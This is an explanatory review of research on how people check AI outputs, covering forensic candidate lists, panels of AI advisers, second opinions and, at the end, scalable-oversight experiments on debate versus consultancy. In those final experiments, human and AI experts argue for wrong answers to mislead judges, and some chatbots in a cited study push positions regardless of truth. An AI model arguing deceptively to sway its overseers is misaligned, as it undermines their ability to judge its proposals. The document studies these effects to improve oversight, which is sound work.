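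Most laboratory studies of AI lists leave this situation out. People who rejected every label in the image experiments still had to name the object themselves, whereas an analyst who correctly rejects every candidate has given the right answer. Accuracy therefore depends on two skills:

accuracy = coverage × (chance of picking the right candidate when listed) + (1 − coverage) × (chance of answering "none" when the person is not listed)

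Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, describe how a fingerprint search works. An examiner uploads a mark from a crime scene. The software, the examiner or both then label features such as the points where ridges end or split. The software searches for prints with a similar pattern of features, and an examiner compares the top candidates, typically the first 10 to 20, with the mark by eye.

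Face searches can run in two modes, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls identification and investigation in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020). In identification mode, the software returns only candidates that score above a threshold, so the list can be empty. Investigation mode has no threshold, so the analyst gets a full list however poor the matches are.

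### Passport photographs

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists like those that Australian passport staff check for fraud. Staff check these lists because someone who applies for a second passport under a false name may already have a photograph in the database. The researchers ran real application photographs through commercial software, which picked the eight most similar faces from more than a million. For half of the lists, they replaced the lowest-scoring face with an older photograph of the applicant. People saw the eight faces in random order and either picked one or answered that the applicant was not there.

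In the first experiment, 36 students judged 300 lists each. They were right 45.1% of the time for applicants in their forties, 41.1% for teenagers and young adults, and 39.0% for children. The second experiment compared untrained people with two groups of passport staff. Reviewers check candidate lists as one of many tasks and had received little training. Examiners specialise in comparing faces and had received much more. Everyone judged 180 lists, with 18 seconds for each.

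| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport reviewers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "none" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the reviewers, but would never have caught a fraud. White and colleagues describe error rates as similar whether or not the applicant was on the list, so when the applicant was absent, reviewers and untrained people picked a stranger roughly half the time.

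On lists without the applicant, examiners' error rate was about 25 percentage points lower than everyone else's. When the applicant was listed, examiners picked the right face about 18 points more often. This second gain came entirely from picking fewer wrong faces, since they answered "none" by mistake about as often as everyone else.

The experiment doesn't show that training caused these differences. Examiners may have taken the job because they were already good at it, and they also discuss cases with other specialists. There were only seven examiners, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. Experience alone did not seem to help. Reviewers had worked at the passport office for eight years on average, and those with longer service were no more accurate. Individual staff scored from 20% to 85%, and White and colleagues suggest using a test like this one to choose staff.

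People do better when the wrong faces look less like the person they are trying to match. In an earlier experiment with line-ups of ten photographs, the error rate was 30%. Those photographs were taken only minutes apart, while the adult applicants' old passport photographs were nearly ten years old on average. But ageing can't explain the errors on lists that did not include the applicant. White and colleagues conclude that searching a huge database makes the reviewer's task harder because the software finds strangers who look very like the applicant.

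Error rates from an experiment with matches on half the lists can't be applied directly to a passport office, where true matches are much rarer. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. If reviewers picked a stranger on half of the lists without a match, they would flag about 200 honest applicants for every fraudulent one they had a chance to catch. Real reviewers probably pick a face much less often, because they know that matches are rare. But people who rarely see a match may also miss more of the real ones, which psychologists call the low prevalence effect. *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison* identifies it as a potential source of error in forensic work.

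### Moving the matching fingerprint

White and colleagues shuffled the faces, so the software's ranking could not have influenced anyone. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, tested the effect of ranking on fingerprint examiners. They added 3,680 candidate lists of 15 prints each to the normal casework of 23 examiners, or 160 lists per examiner. Some lists included the matching print, which the researchers put in one of four positions: first, close to first, close to last or last.

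The matching print's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), an earlier report on the project, found that this effect was strongest when examiners spent little time on a comparison. Examiners also made more false identifications near the top of the list, sometimes when the correct print was further down. The software's scores for the matching prints had no effect.

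In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) summarise the finding that examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top of the list and identified it as a match more often, whether or not it was one.

Spending more time on the top candidate is reasonable in ordinary work, because most true matches appear there. The experiment put matches near the bottom far more often than real searches do, so this habit would probably cause fewer misses in practice. But Gibb and Riemen warn that when software puts 95% of matches first, examiners may pay less attention to the lower candidates or skip them, much as people given ten image labels often missed the correct one.

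The false identifications are more worrying. If the database contains the right person, being ranked first is good evidence that a candidate is that person, but it is weak evidence that the database contains the right person, because some print always comes first. An examiner used to finding matches at the top can easily overlook this difference.

Fingerprint examiners are generally more likely to miss a true match than to declare a false one, the reverse of the pattern in the passport experiment. According to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2017), examiners in the main accuracy studies wrongly matched prints from different people in 0% to 2.6% of comparisons and wrongly excluded prints from the same person in 2.9% to 28%. Examiners in those studies compared one pair of prints at a time, so the figures don't show how often they would choose a wrong print from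 a whole list. When a list has 15 candidates, an examiner has many chances to wrongly match an innocent person's print, even if the error rate for each comparison is small.

### Scores and match labels beside faces

Stewart and Kukucka tested whether a confidence score changes how similar two faces look. They showed 149 people a surveillance image of a robber and three candidate faces, all of presumably innocent people who looked somewhat like him. The faces had confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, which were unrelated to their real similarity to the robber. Participants rated each face's similarity to the robber from 1 to 7, then picked one of the three or "none of them".

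The face scored 98 got an average similarity rating of 4.21, compared with 3.58 for the face scored 90 and 3.20 for the one scored 84. But the scores did not affect whom people picked. The 110 people who chose a face divided almost equally among the three. Only about a quarter of participants correctly answered "none of them".

That last result may be the most important, because the candidates did not look much like the robber. In an earlier test, students had given these three faces average similarity ratings of only about 3 to 3.7 out of 7. People seem to have chosen the best of the three faces instead of asking whether any was good enough. But the researchers did not test a list without scores, so it is unclear whether the scores discouraged people from answering "none".

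The effect on similarity ratings is also less certain than it looks. The face with the highest score always came first on the page and the one with the lowest score last, so the order could have caused some or all of the difference. Participants were not very attentive either. When the researchers asked them whether each of six statements about the candidates was true or false, only 21 of the 149 made at most one mistake.

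Background information had a clearer effect on choices. In a second task, the same people saw another robber and three more innocent candidates, with randomly assigned details about each candidate's past. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51% chose the man described as having convictions for similar crimes, 23% chose the one described as having served in the military, and 26% chose the one described as already in prison at the time of the robbery. This doesn't show that personal details are more persuasive than scores, because the two tasks used different faces. The men were all White in the first task and all Black in the second.

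Telling people that two faces match can also influence their judgement. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some volunteers first saw a decision about whether the faces belonged to the same person, supposedly made by a computer or another human. These decisions shifted volunteers' own judgements by about the same amount whether they thought a computer or a human had made them. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which people followed a fictitious algorithm's labels even after researchers told them to ignore them.

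These experiments show that an AI system's output can change how similar two faces appear, which could make a reviewer's own check less independent. They don't show how sure reviewers become of their final decision, because neither Stewart and Kukucka nor White and colleagues asked. It is also unknown whether ranking makes a candidate list feel easier to check, and the image recognition experiment did not settle this either.

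### Two wrongful arrests

After terrorists bombed trains in Madrid in 2004, the FBI searched its database for a fingerprint from a plastic bag of detonators. The search led examiners to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon. Three FBI examiners and an independent examiner whom Mayfield had hired concluded that the print was his. The authorities held him for two weeks. Investigators then found that the print was a better match for Ouhnane Daoud, whom they already suspected of involvement.

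Drawing on the US Justice Department's investigation, AAAS reports that the examiners saw as many as ten points of unusual similarity between the two prints. Mayfield's print then led them to find further details in the print from the bag that were not there. AAAS adds that knowing Mayfield was a Muslim improperly influenced the examiners.

Daoud was probably not in the FBI's database, in which case the right answer was "none". The software worked as intended and found a very similar print. The examiners took that similarity as evidence of identity, although a search of a large database is likely to turn up a similar print by chance. Several experts checked the result and did not catch the error, perhaps because they were all looking at the same unusually similar print.

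In a more recent case, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home in January 2020 and held him for 30 hours. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, by the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented him, someone had stolen watches from a shop in 2018, and the police sent a blurry image from its surveillance video to the Michigan State Police for a face search. The search returned a possible match, which led to Williams. A prosecutor later apologised, and PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* quotes her as saying that the police investigation had not justified the case.

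A witness may not be able to correct this kind of mistake. If police put the software's candidate in a photo line-up, the witness sees someone the software chose for looking like the thief, next to people it did not choose. The witness may then pick the candidate because of the same resemblance. According to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, line-ups of this kind led to every wrongful arrest involving the technology in Detroit. A settlement now bars the city's police from holding a line-up based only on a face recognition lead.

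### What better software changes

Face recognition software has improved greatly since the passport experiment. In the NIST test that White and colleagues cite, leading systems put the right person among the top ten candidates in 80% to 97% of searches of 1.6 million mugshots. By 2024, one of the best systems, made by NEC, missed only 0.15% of people in a NIST test (ID Tech Wire, *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art*, 2024). IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another vendor, reports that it came first in NIST's latest mugshot tests, including a search of 12 million identities. On visa and border photographs, it made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry.

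Fingerprint software does similarly well with prints taken under controlled conditions. In NIST's 2025 evaluation, software from Tech5 had a miss rate of 0.1%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1-to-N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations*. Crime-scene marks are harder to match because they are often smudged and always show only part of the skin. NIST also warns that the low error rates in its 2020 report on face searches came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, unlike the image in the Williams case.

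A miss rate also covers only searches for people who are in the database. Suppose, as an invented example, that police run 1,000 searches and the database contains the right person in 600 of them:

| Right person ranked first, when in the database | First candidate is right | First candidate is wrong | Right person could still be lower on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 540 | 460 | up to 60 |
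| 99% | 594 | 406 | up to 6 |
| 100% | 600 | 400 | 0 |

Even perfect software would put an innocent person first in 400 of the 1,000 searches if it always had to return a list. The only way to reduce that number is to search a database that includes more of the people being sought. But *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* points out that a larger database also contains more look-alikes. The innocent people at the top of the list will therefore tend to be more convincing matches.

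Better software makes the rest of the list less useful. In the example, when the system with 90% accuracy puts the wrong person first, there is at most a 13% chance that the right person is further down. With 99% accuracy, the chance is at most 1.5%. The reviewer's main task is then to decide whether the first candidate is right, rather than to choose among many. A long list could make this harder if the weaker candidates act as duds and make the first one seem more convincing.

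With a score threshold, the software can return no candidates if none scores high enough. But a blurry photograph can lower the right person's score too, so a threshold strict enough to remove most look-alikes may also remove some true matches. This is presumably why investigators search without a threshold and leave the decision to a person.

That person may be less accurate than the software. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* notes that modern systems are often much better than the average human at identifying faces. A reviewer who overrules a strong match on a clear photograph may therefore be wrong more often than right. The reviewer can contribute more when the photograph is poor or when other evidence, such as an alibi, rules the candidate out. But knowing about an alibi can also distort the reviewer's comparison of the two faces, so it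 may be better for someone else to consider it afterwards.

### Making "none" easier to choose

Gibb and Riemen report that the Dutch police are considering hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates, so that examiners can't assume the first one is right. This would remove a source of bias, but also useful information. If the match is nearly always first, examiners with a shuffled list would have to check many more prints to find it. Gibb and Riemen call for more research before anyone relies on the idea.

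The Dutch police already use other safeguards. Examiners must finish analysing the mark from the crime scene before they see a candidate's print, which makes them less likely to mistakenly see details in the mark that are only in the candidate's print. When one examiner reports a match, two others compare the prints without knowing each other's conclusions. If they disagree, three more examiners can study the case. This might have helped in the Mayfield case, though independent examiners can still make the same mistake if two prints are similar enough.

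Stewart and Kukucka suggest a similar order for face searches, with reviewers recording their own decision before they see the software's score. Reviewers could still change their minds, but any change would be recorded. Stewart and Kukucka also recommend reminding reviewers that the right person may not be on the list, and showing candidates one at a time so that reviewers are less likely to settle for the closest face.

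Stewart and Kukucka also propose a way to find out how often reviewers make false matches. A police line-up normally includes people known to be innocent, so a witness who picks one has clearly made a mistake. But everyone on a candidate list is a possible suspect, so a wrong choice may go unnoticed. They suggest adding similar-looking people who could not have committed the crime, such as people who had already died. If these people made up half of the list and looked as much like the suspect as the other candidates did, a reviewer who simply picked the closest face would choose one of them about half the time.

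This would give supervisors an error rate from real casework and give reviewers some of the feedback they rarely get. But it would make lists longer, and Stewart and Kukucka cite evidence that longer candidate lists reduce accuracy.

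## Advice from several AI systems at once

A user can also get several answers by asking several AI systems the same question, and some products do this automatically. Perplexity, an AI search company, has a feature that runs three models on one question and shows where they agree and differ, according to Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026). Unlike a list from one system, a panel shows how many systems support each answer. That number is more informative when the systems make different mistakes.

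Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions and are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, meaning one adviser's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five such advisers, it would be right 83.7% of the time. But if the advisers all make the same errors, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser.

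Independence also determines how much a vote tells the user:

| Votes of independent advisers, each right 70% of the time | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1–0 | 70% |
| 2–1 | 70% |
| 3–0 | 93% |
| 3–2 | 70% |
| 4–1 | 93% |
| 5–0 | 99% |

Each vote against an answer cancels one vote for it, so only the margin matters. A 3–2 split among five advisers is no better evidence than one adviser's answer. If the advisers share all their errors, a 5–0 vote is right 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser.

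### AI systems often make the same mistakes

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. As a rough illustration, suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time, and they give one shared answer in 77% of cases and answer independently in the rest. The majority would then be right about 72% of the time, so the two extra advisers would add about 2 percentage points, compared with 8 if all three always answered independently.

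Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models are more likely to agree when both are wrong. In one set of tests, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the effect on voting. The majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The best of 15 is hard to beat, but 15 independent models that were each right on 75% of yes-or-no questions would have a correct majority about 98% of the time. In this study, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user could not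 easily have known which one.

Agreement between models can therefore make their answers look more reliable than they are. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models labelled students' mistakes in maths tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with labels that human experts had settled on together. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) similarly found that combining models' decisions helped little when choosing research papers for a review, because the models agreed too much and were individually too inaccurate.

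AI advisers that can read each other's answers are even less independent. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models shift towards a consensus answer they are told about, especially when it is close in meaning to their own.

### One, three or five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested whether people make better decisions with a panel. Their first study had 260 participants from Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person did one of three tasks:

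- **Income:** predict whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in about 1994.
- **Recidivism:** predict whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years.
- **Dating:** predict whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to meet their partner again.

Each person judged 50 cases with help from one, three or five AI advisers. They gave their own answer, read each adviser's prediction and explanation in turn, and answered again. The advisers were decision trees, simple models that predict by checking a series of conditions, and GPT-4o turned each tree's main reasons into a short explanation. The researchers picked trees that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%. Before seeing any advice, people were right about 64% of the time.

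People with three advisers were right significantly more often than people with one on the income task (73.7% vs. 70.6%) and the dating task (a median of 68% vs. 64%). On the recidivism task, the number of advisers made no significant difference. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task, but each group had only 26 to 32 people, and the advantage of five over one on the dating task came close to significance (p = 0.064), so these results don't show that five advisers are worse than three.

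The gains from three advisers were 3 or 4 points, about half of what a majority vote of independent advisers would add. The trees were all trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many errors. Some of the improvement may also have come from spending longer on each case, because people with three advisers had to read three explanations and answer a question about each.

Confidence rose after the advice in most groups, whatever the panel size. On the dating task, for example, it rose by 0.31 points on a seven-point scale with one adviser, 0.13 with three and 0.21 with five. So extra advisers did not make people more confident on average, even where they made people more accurate. Confidence was not rated in percentages, so the calibration gap can't be calculated. Panel size also had no significant effect on how confusing people found the advice or how much they felt it eased the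 burden of deciding, though some wrote that disagreement between advisers had confused them.

### What happens when one adviser dissents

These averages don't show the large difference between panels that agreed and panels that did not. The table covers cases where a person had three advisers and first gave a different answer from most of them.

| Task | Votes | Switched to the majority when it was right | Kept their own answer when the majority was wrong |
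|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3–0 | 90% | 21% |
| Income | 2–1 | 46% | 60% |
| Recidivism | 3–0 | 54% | 42% |
| Recidivism | 2–1 | 31% | 75% |
| Dating | 3–0 | 59% | 32% |
| Dating | 2–1 | 37% | 65% |

On the income task, people who were right gave up their answer 79% of the time when all three advisers disagreed with them, and 40% of the time when one adviser dissented from the other two. Dissent therefore cut overreliance by about half, but it also halved how often people accepted advice that would have corrected them.

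People were not very good at telling right advice from wrong, whether the panel was split or unanimous. When the income panel split, they switched to the majority 46% of the time if it was right and 40% if it was wrong. On the recidivism and dating tasks, they followed a unanimous panel slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right. However, each person saw few such cases, so small differences mean little.

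A panel can still improve accuracy because unanimous panels tend to be right more often than split ones, and people followed the unanimous panels more. People could benefit from this even if they couldn't judge any single piece of advice.

Dissent is therefore most useful when it marks a doubtful case. Suppose a designer added a dissenter to every unanimous panel, regardless of the evidence, and people responded as they did on the income task. They would keep 39 more right answers for every 100 cases in which they disagreed with a wrong majority, but miss 44 corrections for every 100 in which they disagreed with a right one. The dissenter would help only if the majority was wrong in more than about 53% of the cases in which people disagreed with it. Making two AI systems argue for opposite answers also guarantees dissent, so any benefit has to come from the arguments.

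This calculation assumes that the dissent caused the change in behaviour, which is uncertain. Tsuchiya and Baba did not control when the advisers agreed, and the advisers probably agreed more often on easy cases. Before seeing the advice, people were already more confident in the income cases where the panel was unanimous (3.90, compared with 3.47 in the others).

With three advisers, confidence rose by 0.4 to 0.5 points after unanimous advice and fell by about 0.2 points after split advice. This could improve resolution, since people would be surer when the panel was more likely to be right. But the study does not report confidence separately for panels that were unanimous and wrong, where extra confidence would do the most harm.

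With five advisers, people's confidence stayed about the same when one adviser disagreed with the rest, and their accuracy still improved on every task. When the advisers split 3–2, accuracy did not improve significantly on any task, and confidence fell significantly on the income and recidivism tasks. The researchers attributed this to confusion from too many conflicting opinions. A simpler explanation, which could also be true, is that people had less to gain from the advice, because a 3–2 majority of independent advisers is only as reliable as one adviser.

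### The same arguments from more voices

People may follow a unanimous panel because they take agreement as evidence (informational conformity) or because they feel pressure to fit in (normative conformity). In an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, the other members of a group all gave the same wrong answer to an easy visual question, and participants went along with them in 37% of trials.

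Tsuchiya and Baba believe that both kinds of conformity played a part in their study, but their evidence for social pressure is thin. Average ratings of how pushy the AI felt were between 1.1 and 1.6 in every group, on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers also tested 18 correlations between how often people switched to the AI's answer and how much pressure they felt or how intelligent they thought the AI was. Three were significant, when about one would be expected by chance. In a second study, with 88 new people, giving the three advisers human faces, names and a conversational style did not significantly change participants' accuracy or reliance.

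In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) better isolated the effect of the number of chatbots by keeping the arguments the same. They had 93 people discuss two social issues, including whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads, with one, three or five chatbots, and the larger groups divided the same arguments among more speakers. When the chatbots disagreed with them, people who talked to three moved 0.51 points towards the chatbots' view on a six-point scale, while people who talked to one moved 0.16 points away from it.

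Five chatbots did not persuade people more than three did, and on one of the two issues the number of chatbots made no significant difference. People who faced several opposing chatbots reported more pressure to agree, rating it about 3.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.9 for people who faced one. They did not feel significantly more influenced by the chatbots' information. However, these were questions of opinion, and people may be more willing to treat agreement as evidence when a question has a right answer.

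Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, studied both kinds of question in an experiment where 127 people held group chats with three GPT-4o chatbots. In one group, all three chatbots always opposed the person's view. In a second, one opposed it and two supported it. In a third, the two supporters changed sides one after the other.

On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and most when all three chatbots opposed them. Halfway through, their confidence had risen more than that of people with only one opponent. When chatbots that had supported a person gradually switched sides, confidence rose later but also ended up higher than with one opponent. The chatbots based their positions on what each person believed, whether or not it was true, so their agreement was not evidence about the right answer and did not justify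 greater confidence.

Some people suspected that the chatbots' agreement was coordinated when they sounded repetitive or scripted, and some dismissed the supportive ones as "yes-men". Lee and Lee suggest showing users whether AI advisers share sources, tools or memory, so that people can judge how independent the advisers are. They also suggest waiting before showing users that the advisers agree.

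Even a single AI system can make people more confident by repeating its answer. In a small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants asked ChatGPT follow-up questions about its answers. Some said they became more confident because it gave the same answer several times. The follow-up questions did not make participants more accurate, and participants changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases.

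### Second opinions

When two advisers disagree, there is no majority to follow, so people must decide which one to believe. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* reports earlier research showing that people give human advice less weight when advisers disagree. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested whether the same is true of AI advice. They asked people to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right about 15 of them.

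In the first experiment, 428 people saw either the AI's answer alone or the AI's answer and another crowd worker's. The researchers had picked workers who agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews. All three kinds of second opinion led people to follow fewer of the AI's wrong answers (less overreliance) but also to reject more of its right ones (more underreliance). With the workers who agreed most with the AI, people followed its wrong answers about 12 percentage points less often and rejected its right answers about 6 points more often. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, these changes roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not change significantly.

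At these rates, a second opinion would raise accuracy only if the AI was wrong on more than about a third of the reviews, so it is less likely to help as AI systems improve. People also took significantly longer when the second opinion came from workers who agreed with the AI on half of the reviews or fewer.

The second opinions in this experiment were not very good. Judging by the published agreement rates, the workers who agreed most with the AI were right on about 72% of the reviews, and those who agreed least were right on only about 42%, which is worse than chance. Better second opinions might have helped more. But people relied less on the AI whenever the second opinion disagreed with it, whether the AI was right or wrong. Surprisingly, agreement did not increase their reliance, and they followed the AI's wrong answers less often even when the second opinion supported those answers.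 Lu and colleagues suggest that people used the second opinions to judge how good the AI was in general, instead of working out who was right about each review.

The second experiment, with 516 people, tested whether the source of a second opinion matters. Some people were told that it came from another worker, and others that it came from another AI system. The stated source made no significant difference. In two of the four groups with second opinions, accuracy was significantly lower than with the AI alone. However, the "other AI" answers were the same workers' answers with a new label. A real second AI would probably share more of the first one's errors, so it would interrupt people with a disagreement less often but also catch fewer mistakes.

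### Asking for a second opinion

Most of the harm came from disagreement when the AI was right. In the third experiment, Lu and colleagues therefore let people click a button when they wanted a second opinion. Among all 336 participants, this option did not significantly reduce overreliance, and it still increased underreliance. But most people who had the button never used it.

The results were more promising for the 31 people who asked for a second opinion at least once and received it from the workers who agreed most with the AI. They followed the AI's wrong answers 47% of the time, compared with 61% for people of similar backgrounds who couldn't ask for second opinions, and they did not reject significantly more of its right answers. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, but that difference was not significant. When the second opinions came from the workers who agreed least with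 the AI, people who asked for them also relied less on its wrong answers, but they rejected more of its right ones.

One possible reason for the better result is that people have some idea of when they need help. Those who used the button asked for second opinions slightly more often when the AI was wrong, but this difference was not quite significant either. The comparison is also weak because people chose whether to ask. Those who did may have trusted the AI less from the start, and matching them with others by age, education and similar traits cannot rule that out.

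### Several passages from one AI system

A single language model may also give different answers when someone asks it the same question more than once. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) studied how people respond to this by giving 252 people one, two or three AI-generated passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The correct passages named the United Kingdom and the incorrect ones named Germany. People then answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's ability.

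People who read conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable. On average, they understood the material about as well as people whose passages agreed. However, after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the share of correct passages, conflict was associated with better comprehension. This association was clear for people who read two passages but not for those who read three. Several people said that noticing the conflict had made them stop and think.

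Lee and colleagues also used their data to estimate how comprehension would vary with the AI's accuracy. Comprehension was slightly better with two passages than with one at every accuracy level from 50% to 98%, but worse with three until accuracy was close to 100%. Reading several passages lowered people's opinion of the AI even when it was highly accurate, so they might come to distrust a good system.

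Conflict between passages also made people less likely to adopt the AI's answer. Among people who started with the right answer, 18 of 19 gave it up after seeing only incorrect passages, compared with 11 of 16 who saw three conflicting passages, most of them wrong. But conflict weakened good advice about as much. Among people who started with a wrong answer, 36 of 38 corrected it when all the passages were right, compared with 27 of 38 when only most were. The experiment used only one factual question, and some people may have reported what the passages said instead of what they believed.

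A newer experiment supports the same conclusion. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested displays that split an AI's advice into separate outputs for different types of data, so that people could see whether the outputs agreed. The displays changed how often people followed correct advice but had no detectable effect on how often they rejected wrong advice. Across the experiment, people overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they rejected about two correct suggestions for every wrong one.

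## Reviewing AI proposals: one argued answer against two

Someone who labels a photograph with an AI's help can look at the photograph, but an overseer who must approve, reject or choose among an AI's proposals often has much less to go on. Suppose an AI plans how to move a company's customer records to a new database. The AI has read all the old software, while the engineer who reviews the plan has read very little of it. If the plan loses one record in 10,000, nobody may ever notice, in which case the engineer can't learn from the mistake. The AI also wrote the plan, any alternatives and the arguments for each.

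Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and much of their work compares two ways of informing a human judge. In consultancy, one expert argues for one answer. In debate, two experts argue for opposite answers and can attack each other's claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy is close to how people use AI now, because they often have to decide whether to accept one model's answer. Supporters of debate hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that a judge who couldn't find the truth alone can recognise it when two experts disagree.

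### Arguments about a story the judge cannot read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used science-fiction stories to give the experts more information than the judge. The experts could read the whole story, while the judge saw only a question about it, two possible answers and whatever the experts wrote or quoted. The 19 participants, most of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, acted as both experts and judges.

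In a debate, each expert defended one of the answers. In a consultancy, a single expert defended an answer chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time. Software marked genuine quotations from the story, so nobody could invent evidence. Consultants could write and quote twice as much per round as each debater, which kept the maximum amount of text the same. After each round, judges gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. Their score was:

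score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times they continued)

Judges in consultancies also saw both possible answers, so the experiment tests the effect of hearing arguments for both answers instead of one. A reviewer who receives one plan and no alternatives has less information than these judges did.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 74% | 84% |
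| Average number of rounds | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Calibration error | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Average score | −1.24 | −0.89 |

The calibration error is the average distance between confidence and accuracy across groups of judgments with similar stated confidence, so overconfidence in one group can't cancel out underconfidence in another. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be overconfident in consultancies and underconfident in debates. Above 90%, they were overconfident in both.

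A judge who put 50% on each answer and stopped immediately would have scored −1. The consultancy judges scored worse than that on average, even though they were right 74% of the time, because the formula heavily penalizes confident mistakes and deducts points for extra rounds.

The difference in accuracy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the test treated sessions as independent although the same people judged many of them. The researchers also added consultancies partway through, so the two formats had somewhat different participants. Their error analysis gives a plausible reason for the difference. Dishonest consultants misled judges 40% of the time, and in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong answer, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of the consultant. In a debate, the opponent could quote it. Judges agreed afterwards that consultancies felt considerably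 harder.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate had no advantage. GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers, and judges in consultancies were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of story questions with a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and software picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Twenty-one trained judges gave 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were right 78% of the time with one argued answer (consultancy) and 88% with two (debate), compared with about 60% for people who saw no arguments.

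Debate judges were underconfident on average, and the probabilities they gave were more accurate than those of consultancy judges. Their confidence also helped to identify mistakes. In debates that judges only read, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. An organisation could act on those judgments and send the rest to a specialist. These judges received no feedback after their initial training, whereas judges in the earlier experiment learned the right answer after every session, so this result is more relevant to overseers.

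Debates and consultancies had the same 900-word limit, so debate's advantage didn't come from giving judges more to read. Khan and colleagues do not compare how long each format took. In a survey partway through the project, 12 of the 16 judges who replied found debates easier to judge than consultancies, and three found them about equally hard. Judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read the transcript.

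These results depend on evidence the judge can trust. In another test with AI judges, accuracy fell in both formats when the experts could argue but not quote, because those defending wrong answers could lie more easily. For the database plan, the equivalent of a verified quotation might be a test result that the AI can't alter.

### Judges with opinions, and newer models

Unlike readers of an obscure science-fiction story, reviewers often have views about what they are judging. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, with help from one or two GPT-4o advisers that could cite reference sources. Each task took about 11 minutes on average.

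Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Most of debate's advantage came from people with mainstream views, whose final accuracy was 71% with debate and 56% with consultancy. Sceptics' final accuracy was 69% with debate and 64% with consultancy, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Debate also improved the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a person's stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. Debate judges scored 0.231, while consultancy judges scored 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. People in both groups were still overconfident, especially when their stated confidence was above 80%. Among people with mainstream views who began and ended with a wrong answer, confidence rose by 20 points after a consultancy and 10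 after a debate.

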